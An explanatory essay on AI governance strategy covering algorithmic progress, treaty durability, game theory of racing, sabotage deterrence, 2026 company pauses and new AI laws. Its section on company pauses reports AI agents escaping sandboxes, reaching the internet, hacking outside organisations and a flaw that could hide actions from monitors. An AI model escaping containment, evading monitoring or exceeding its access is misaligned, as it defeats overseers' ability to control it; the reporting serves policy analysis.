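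The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that had taken different tests on a single scale and finds faster progress, though the result is broadly consistent with earlier work.

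Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing capability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, including the training that follows pre-training. One reader thought this too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on the tests, and test questions leak into training data. The reader added that newer models do more of their reasoning while answering, so some of the compute may have moved from training to use. The post's author accepted the first two points as important limitations but wasn't sure about the third, since algorithmic progress consists of new ways of training.

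*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, warns that existing estimates of algorithmic progress depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. Much of the progress may also come from better training data, in which case a government trying to slow it would have to monitor data sets as well as research on algorithms.

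### How long a hidden project would need

The same fall in the compute needed helps anyone who has hidden chips. Plan A estimates that governments would miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips. A project with that share would need methods about 67 times as efficient (1 ÷ 0.015) to do what all the world's chips could have done when the deal began. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, reaching that efficiency would take ln 67 ÷ ln g years.

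| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years to make up a factor of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Slow end of the usual range in computing | 12.1 |
| 2-fold | Fast end of the usual range in computing | 6.1 |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 estimate | 3.8 |
| 6-fold | Top of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range | 2.3 |
| 16-fold | Low end of MIRI's catch-up estimate | 1.5 |
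| 60-fold | High end of MIRI's catch-up estimate | 1.0 |

The table's first two rows rest on a survey in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that better algorithms in other fields have often been worth a doubling of compute every one to two years. No single company has all the world's chips, so matching the leading company would take less time. Plan A estimates that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the project would match those companies in about 3.1 years.

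Yet the same authors expect a secret project to need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. A project with 1.5% of the chips has to make up a factor of 67. For that alone to take ten years, AI methods would have to improve by no more than about 1.5-fold a year, half the usual estimate. One reader found this baffling, because the countries that race in the scenario reach superintelligence about a year after the point where Plan A pauses. He asked why a covert project would need a decade to do one year's work.

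Part of the answer is that the racing countries have far more chips. Plan A describes a covert project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in a world that has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research. A small stock of chips slows both training and the search for better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past breakthroughs, which found that the largest needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, so researchers couldn't just discover them on small models and scale them up.

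The hidden project also can't get much help from the legal ones. Plan A has companies publish their methods, but it steers them towards improving AI by adding chips, so that there is less to publish. Monitors would notice anyone using the most capable legal systems to do secret AI research. The hidden project also has further to go than assumed in the table, because it must overtake legal systems that are still improving.

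These are good reasons to expect longer than 3.8 years, but how much longer is very uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling a current best guess and says many members of the team had different intuitions about it. They put the chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%.

That figure could be too low for two reasons. First, if AI systems take over AI research, improvements in software might speed up further improvements, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that limits on hardware would then no longer prevent very rapid progress. The Chicago team's finding is evidence against this, though it describes research by humans. Second, somebody might discover a much more efficient kind of AI. Byrnes expects researchers to reach AGI by experimenting with small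 models and publishing what they find, after which tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence from scratch. Plan A's side replied that people have thought about brain-like designs for quite a while without success, so such discoveries must be rare. Relying on that rarity is reasonable for ten years but less so for a permanent limit, because even a rare discovery becomes likely given enough time.

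### Treaties that lapsed and treaties that lasted

Plan A treats politics as a bigger threat to the deal than secret projects. It estimates about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or significantly degrades before 2040. If the deal starts in 2030 and the risk is the same every year, that is about 6.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of the deal surviving intact would be about 25% after 20 years, 3% after 50 and 0.1% after a century. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%.

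Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the main reason Plan A doesn't simply wait is that the deal could collapse. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. He concludes that a deal needs to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Making the limit last longer by completely stopping improvements in chips and algorithms might require measures he calls "authoritarian-seeming".

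He chose treaties that failed, but others have done much better. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, has 193 members, and has no expiry date. Its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member has ratified it, and countries have stopped making nearly all of those chemicals. A limit can also become permanent after a trial period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty first ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

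The successful treaties required less of their members. Companies developed substitutes for the chemicals that damage ozone, a fund helped poorer countries to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Chemical weapons are seldom decisive for a country with a strong modern army. New START limited the weapons that Russia and the United States value most. Tool AI is meant to play the same role as the substitute chemicals, but it can do so only if governments believe that tools give them most of what superintelligence would. Aguirre's precedent, that armies could probably create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers and have chosen not to, also depends on what governments want. He concedes that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly desire.

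Both successful treaties have also survived cheating. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China made a banned ozone-depleting gas, until scientists noticed it in the atmosphere and emissions fell again. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and, according to international investigators, used sarin in 2017. The ozone layer is still healing, and the chemical weapons treaty remains in force. A superintelligence ban might not survive a single serious violation, and a secret training run doesn't release a gas that distant instruments can detect.

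Agreements about AI could become more stable over time if methods of detecting cheating improve faster than methods of hiding it. In Plan A, reliable lie detectors eventually let leaders prove that they aren't running secret projects. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, describes how anyone who refused the test would need an excuse. The review also points out that AI systems could take over much of the enforcement as they become more capable. But governments could hardly rely on AI inspectors they didn't trust to enforce a permanent ban, so this approach needs a good deal of alignment research first.

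Nobody can promise that a deal will hold, so its designers also have to plan for its collapse. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast summary, explains that the two countries would destroy the chips made since the agreement, either with off switches that each rival controlled or by attacking new data centres, which would be placed in third countries to make an attack less likely to start a war. That would undo much of the growth in compute, but not the improvement in methods. One reader of the scenario argued that Plan A's open research could make a collapse more dangerous than the original race, because dozens of laboratories around the world might by then know enough to build superintelligence, where previously only a few had been close. A ban that restricted research would leave less knowledge behind, but even then, each year of leaks and private discoveries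 would shorten the time people had to react if the ban ended.

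## Whether companies and states would hold back

Any limit on AI, temporary or permanent, works only if companies and governments that could go faster choose not to. Carlsmith doubts that each of them always gains by rushing, and he explains why with a simple example of two rival countries.

### Two countries and a stag hunt

In Carlsmith's example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and if humanity survives, your country leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the rival leads if humanity survives. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the surviving world is somewhere between the other two in value.

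To compare these outcomes, count extinction as 0, a world your country leads as 1, a shared world as m and a world the rival leads as r. If the rival holds back, you get 0.5 on average by rushing and 0.9m by holding back too, so holding back is better when m is above about 0.56. A government that thinks a shared world is 60% as good as one it dominates would therefore hold back out of self-interest if its rival did, even without a treaty. The threshold rises as rushing becomes less dangerous. If rushing carried a 30% risk of extinction instead of 50%, m would have to be above 0.78.

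If the rival is rushing, the answer changes. Suppose that each country then has an even chance of being first.

| Your average payoff | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9m | 0.4r |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2r |

In the right-hand column, rushing is always better, because r can't be more than 1. So when m is above 0.56, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can give up and catch a hare alone, so each wants to wait only if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating even when the other cooperates, so both cheat and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

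The same example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the governments value sharing less. Suppose each considers a world led by its rival as bad as extinction, so r is 0. If m is between 0.28 and 0.56, both would still prefer joint restraint to a race, but each would cheat if it could, so an agreement would need enforcement. If m is below 0.28, they would rather race than share. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule, and a government that takes this danger seriously will have a low r and perhaps a low m.

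Even in a stag hunt, each side has to trust the other. With r at 0 and m at 0.6, a government does better by holding back only if it is at least 86% sure its rival will too. With r at 0.5 and m at 0.75, it needs to be only 46% sure. Inspections help by raising that confidence, even if nobody is punished. But Carlsmith worries that countries that had stopped each other's big training runs would still race in secret to find better methods.

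He also describes a more hopeful version, in which a second racer adds its own danger. Suppose both countries would build superintelligence, and their projects would fail independently. Humanity would then survive a two-way race only 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), compared with 40% if your country stayed out. If a surviving racer has an even chance of leading, staying out is better whenever r is above one third. Two governments with r above that threshold would therefore both hold back, whatever each expected the other to do.

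One government that is badly mistaken about the risk is enough to start a race between two that would otherwise have avoided it. A leader who thinks misalignment is a fantasy might put the risk of extinction at 2% whatever anyone does. Rushing alone then looks worth 0.98 and sharing looks worth 0.98m, so the leader rushes however trustworthy the rival is. If the leader also expects to win, a treaty that slows everyone looks like a bad deal. A better-informed rival that expects the leader to rush is in the right-hand column of the table, where its best move is to rush too.

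Misjudging the other side can do the same damage. If each government assumes its rival will defect, both will defect, and the assumption will become self-fulfilling. This is Carlsmith's main reason for objecting to loose talk of an arms race. He argues only that nobody should assume the worst kind of game, not that the real incentives favour slowing down without enforcement.

### The case against racing

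The argument for racing has had powerful supporters. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI. The same year, Amodei wrote about an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear lead, deny its adversaries chips, and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country that is likely to win. At first they grant their opponents' main assumption that a country with sole control of AGI would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They then change the payoffs in three steps, where only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

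| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt.

The first step rests on the dangers of a race. Alignment research addresses only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others are misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war to stop a rival getting AGI, a cascade of social breakdowns, and people gradually handing power to machines. A race could also undermine nuclear deterrence. If a country feared that a rival could use AI to locate its missiles and submarines and destroy them in a first strike, it would have to take ambiguous warnings more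 seriously, even if no rival had that ability.

They also dispute that alignment research can make a race safe. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a system fails it. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

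The second step is that a country one generation ahead in AI may not be able to dominate the others, and might need to be 15 generations ahead. Rivals would try to prevent such a lead by stealing model weights or attacking data centres. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were writing, most experts put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only level 5 stops the best-resourced state hackers. The leader might still pull away if AI began to improve itself rapidly, but it would then be more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case nobody would have the advantage.

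The third step is the claim that countries can reduce the risks further by cooperating on safety techniques, testing and verification, so joint restraint is worth more than just not racing.

The arguments are good, but the table makes them look tidier than they are. The first step, which has the most support, doesn't change anybody's best move, because racing against a racer is still better than holding back alone. The stag hunt results entirely from the other two steps, which depend on how far ahead a leader can get and how well rivals can cooperate. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have taken the first step further. A country that races alone also cuts corners on safety, so its payoff of 4 should have fallen too. In Carlsmith's example, where the lone racer faces a 50% chance of extinction, that danger alone can be enough to make holding back worthwhile.

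They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because they don't think any country can be certain. In 2025, they denied that a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers were moving between countries and laboratories, and companies were publishing the weights of many of their best models. They also cited a review that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. These conditions can change quickly, so a government that relies on them has to keep checking.

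### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If rivals don't trust each other enough to hold back, threats might restrain them instead. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the mutually assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed headed for superintelligence, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort by bombing data centres. Powers that expect this response have little reason to start such a project.

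Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage removes the reward for rushing ahead alone. It doesn't require rivals to trust each other or a world body to certify anything. Carlsmith thinks a serious advantage of MAIM is that it could grow out of existing rivalries without central organisation. It could also buy time for alignment research and treaties.

But he says such a regime looks "dangerously unstable" at first glance, partly because it works only while countries can't defend their projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how it could fail. They note that few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wartime. A well-funded project could make sabotage and cyberattacks less effective by using thousands of AI agents to find and fix its own security flaws. Missiles would then be the only threat left. A government might fire at a building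 because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there, and the response could be nuclear.

Companies already have strong reasons to improve their security. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). These measures make a dangerous system harder to steal, and presumably harder for a foreign government to sabotage.

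MAIM also depends on leaders believing that their rivals find rapid AI progress intolerable and would act on that. A leader who doesn't believe this may carry on and provoke an attack. Nuclear powers have had decades to learn where the red lines are, but AI capabilities change every few months. Sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably couldn't stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a project do without the large data centres that make easy targets.

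Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that countries might deter each other with AI systems built to prevail over a powerful enemy. They think such systems would have unusually strong reasons to seek power, and that their designers would have reasons to encourage it. They don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race also increases the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. Sabotage looks more useful as a backstop to an agreement, as in Plan A, than as a substitute for one.

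### What companies have done

The first prominent test of voluntary restraint came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree quickly. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one.

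Companies did make promises of their own. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next systems. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy without that unconditional pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the two-country example, it went from promising to hold back whatever its rivals did to holding back only when it was well ahead. That may be a sensible response to a race, and a promise that a company would break under pressure doesn't reassure anybody. But if every company adopts the same condition, none will pause when the race is closest, which is when a pause might matter most.

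Pauses happened later that year anyway.

| Company | What came before | Length and scope | What the company did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment | Two weeks for some training of its latest models, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Moved resources to safety |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks, covering its riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Worked on alignment and security |
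| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, covering its most capable models | Attacked its own defences with AI agents and repaired them |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident, by Amodei's account | At least six weeks, covering the main training of its next model | Moved staff to safety and strengthened its security |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), in Time magazine, covered the first of these, a pause that followed the Hugging Face hack in July. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra six days later, so the pause can't have delayed that release by much.

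OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and ended its September pause in training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy route to the internet that an agent could use while hiding from OpenAI's monitors.

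Outsiders could confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough.

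Anthropic's delay comes closer to what Carlsmith wants, because the company made the next stage depend on a standard instead of waiting for an accident. Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require more safety and better alignment than it had yet achieved before training its next generation of models. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had been improving capabilities moved to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some, but far from all, of the delay. He also said the company would extend the pause if progress by January wasn't good enough.

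Anthropic announced this 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, when it had new shareholders to please. That is some evidence that a company can hold back under commercial pressure. But these are small sacrifices compared with what supporters of buying time want. Amodei has called for "an extra year or two", and even one year is almost nine times as long as six weeks. Also, most of the known work during OpenAI's September pause was on containing agents, which helps people survive a misaligned system but doesn't make the system aligned.

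### Asking to be stopped

The companies' own staff have attributed the short pauses to competition. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

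Within a week, four paying subscribers to AI services had filed a class action against the companies in California, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that rivals who agree to develop products more slowly are breaking antitrust law and giving customers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

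Supporting a proposal in public isn't the same as making an agreement, and the suit may fail, but it exposes a real obstacle. Antitrust law allows restraint by one company, which does least to end a race, more readily than joint restraint, which could end one. That is reasonable in most industries, where competitors who agree to do less are usually cheating their customers. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government to mediate discussions of joint restraint "or at least enable" them.

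A law that binds everyone would avoid the problem, and by 30 November the companies were asking for one. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that on the day of Amodei's second essay, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

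David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. He is right that such rules can protect the companies that ask for them, so a call for restraint could be another way to compete. But the objection applies more to the audits than to the proposed wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next. The wait would hold back the companies with the best models most, including Anthropic.

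### Washington and Beijing

The US government's main response so far has been a voluntary White House accord, which Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. The companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and for now a company that found it inconvenient could leave. Supporters of durable governance might still see it as the start of an institution, since auditors could later acquire legal powers. Ya Libnan reported that by the start of December there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

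The United States and China have also started talking. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

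These modest measures address two of the weak points in the two-country game. Shared testing methods could correct false beliefs about how dangerous AI is, if both governments accept the results. An alert channel makes it less likely that one government will mistake the other's accident for an attack. But a government would not learn from either measure whether its rival is holding back, and it would need to know that before holding back itself.

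Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's position is easier to take because China is behind, so it would lose less from a slowdown, and because a call for coordination commits him to very little. But if Chinese officials believe Trump, they should expect the United States to keep going, and in a stag hunt that gives China a reason to keep going too.

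The meeting did produce one agreement. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is durable governance rather than a way to buy time, because a rule about who gives the orders would matter just as much if every military AI system were perfectly aligned. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since inspectors can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

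Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own. If so, the United States has more room to slow down than talk of a race suggests, although Bessent drew the opposite conclusion. Chip controls can support restraint by lengthening a country's lead, but only if the country uses that lead to work on safety.

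The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the major disputes the summit left open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their talks have so far produced no binding international limit on training or deploying frontier AI. Governance needs such a limit whether it is meant to buy time for alignment or to be the solution itself.

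A few months without a treaty is weak evidence that there will never be one, because governments usually take years to negotiate arms control. Carlsmith thinks people underestimate how far political will could shift once AI is visibly changing everyone's life, and he repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people. But in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face hack and the companies' calls for a slowdown, the two governments best placed to impose one agreed only to warn each other about future incidents.

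## How each view divides law, compute controls and research funding

Legislatures and donors can act without a treaty. Several governments have passed AI laws, and philanthropists are spending far more on safety than they did two years ago. Supporters of buying time, permanent limits and lasting institutions would often back the same laws and grants, but they would pursue them in a different order and stop at different points. The table shows what their arguments imply. Many people, including Aguirre and Carlsmith, combine positions from different columns.

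| | Buying time | Permanent limits | Lasting institutions and spread power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Approval before each more capable generation, until alignment methods work | A ban on superintelligence that outlasts a technical solution | Audits, incident reports and liability, with no end date |
| Compute controls | A training threshold that rises in stages | A cap that officials lower as training methods improve | A record of who has the chips, and wide access for safe uses |
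| Verification research | Monitoring that works soon and lasts for one agreement | Ways to find ever smaller hidden projects | Tools for checking what companies and governments say about their AI |
| Technical alignment research | The largest share | A small share, or left to companies | Hidden loyalties, robustness and groups of agents |
| Public advocacy | Persuade the people who will decide at the critical moment | Keep a majority in favour for decades | Help the public contest decisions |
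| Measures against concentration of power | Expiry dates on emergency powers | Checks on whoever enforces the ban | The largest share |

### A threshold as a brake or a licence

Supporters of buying time would first fund rules that can delay the next training run. Those rules could shrink to ordinary product safety law once developers showed that their alignment methods worked on the next generation of models. This group would consider a year's halt in which nobody learned anything a failure, even if every company obeyed. Supporters of a permanent limit would consider it a success because nobody built superintelligence. They would spend first on a clear prohibition and the staff to enforce it. Supporters of lasting institutions would start with reporting duties and a competent agency, and would judge the agency by the problems it caught and made companies fix.

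A training threshold could serve any of these purposes. Sanders's bill would stop all training at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new department was ready. EU law uses the same number to presume that a model carries systemic risk, but developers may keep training if they assess and reduce that risk. Illinois and New York set their threshold ten times higher and mostly require documents.

Illinois legislators could turn the state's frontier AI law into a standing licence or a pause with small changes. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a yearly statement and pay a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state's emergency agency has no power to refuse it on safety grounds.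 If legislators added a safety case to the form and let the agency reject it, Illinois would have a standing licence. If they told the agency to accept no filings for new models until 2028, the state would have a pause.

The purpose of a compute threshold also affects how legislators should set it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten. A temporary limit can still work after the two-year drop, but a permanent licensing system needs someone who can lower the threshold. Illinois wrote its threshold into the statute, and the agency can recommend changes in a yearly report, first due by January 2029.

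Illinois and New York also apply most of their duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold spares small companies some paperwork, which is sensible if the aim is to supervise an industry. It makes less sense if the aim is to slow AI development, because a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very dangerous system before selling anything. Such a laboratory would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the models it released, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit.

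### What officials can do under the new laws

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. New York's governor had signed the final version of the state's law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

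| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Outside check | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | No audit |
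| Filing | Notice that a company is developing one of the most advanced models | Statement every year, with a fee | Statement every two years, with a fee |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to hold back a model on safety grounds | Can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it | None | None |

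The EU has by far the strongest powers, which the Commission exercises through its AI Office (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The office can demand documents, with fines for companies that refuse. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, which may include looking at source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, take the model off the market. If a company offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case.

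This procedure suits a permanent supervisor better than someone who needs to stop a company quickly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice", and adds that in one important way "nothing changes in August". Taking models off the market also does little about a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents hacked Hugging Face.

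Christoph compares the office's position with the Commission's enforcement of its rules for large online platforms. Within months of those rules beginning to apply in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made platforms take compliance more seriously. If he is right, the approach worked as institution-building. But for someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, a year spent convincing companies that the regulator is serious is a large part of the time available.

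The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Even a well-funded regulator therefore can't supervise immediately, which is the strongest reason for people who otherwise disagree to start building the agency now.

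Illinois relies more on auditors. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's safety rules, including the framework the developer wrote for itself. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all the materials it reasonably needs and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

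This auditor oversees a company and doesn't certify that any model is ready. A developer could pass the audit by following its own framework, even if that framework was too weak for the models it was training. It could also release several models between audits. To buy time, legislators would need an auditor who examines each new system before training or release, judges it against a standard the company didn't write, and can stop the project by refusing approval. Supporters of lasting institutions would keep the yearly audit too, because a company that is careful one year may not be careful the next. They might also want the state to choose the auditor, since one that depends on the company to rehire it has a reason to be lenient.

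The fines are too small to slow developers down. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of that, while the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. Illinois can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement, which would come to $42,000 for a six-week delay like Anthropic's. These penalties may still be enough to enforce disclosure, because a company that hides an incident also risks its reputation if the public finds out.

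New York has no auditors, but it has created an office, paid for by the companies, within its Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Illinois has similar duties. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law. Almost nothing in the act delays AI, but somebody who wanted to buy time would need most of the same information to know when to ask for a delay.

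Legislators have found this kind of law easy to support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Sanders's much stricter bill is still in committee. The Illinois vote is good evidence that advocates can get disclosure and audit requirements passed, but very little evidence that the same legislators would vote to stop a training run.

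### What research to pay for

Plans that buy time need verification research early. The monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one or two years to develop, so a government that waited for an agreement before paying for it would spend part of the slowdown without proper inspections. This research could end once inspectors could trust their measurements for the length of the deal. A permanent limit needs the research to continue, because better training methods let a violator use fewer chips each year. People who want power to be spread out would fund tools that let a court, a journalist or another government check a company's claims. The tools would be useful even if no country ever agreed to slow down.

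By 2025, Britain's government was funding work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed addition to AI chips that would enforce agreed rules about their use, through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Private donors are less likely to fund all the remaining work, since a device for checking chips is worth little until governments require chipmakers to install it.

Supporters of buying time would put most of their research money into technical alignment until its methods can be trusted on superintelligence. Supporters of a permanent ban have less reason to fund alignment and could leave it to companies that hope to have the ban lifted, but that would be a mistake if enforcing the ban eventually takes trustworthy AI inspectors. Supporters of lasting institutions would fund narrower questions, such as whether a system has a hidden loyalty or how groups of agents behave. Casper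 would go further and move effort away from alignment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for outside researchers. That figure excludes later contributions and the institute's own staff costs.

### Where the money and people are

The main private funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

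| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
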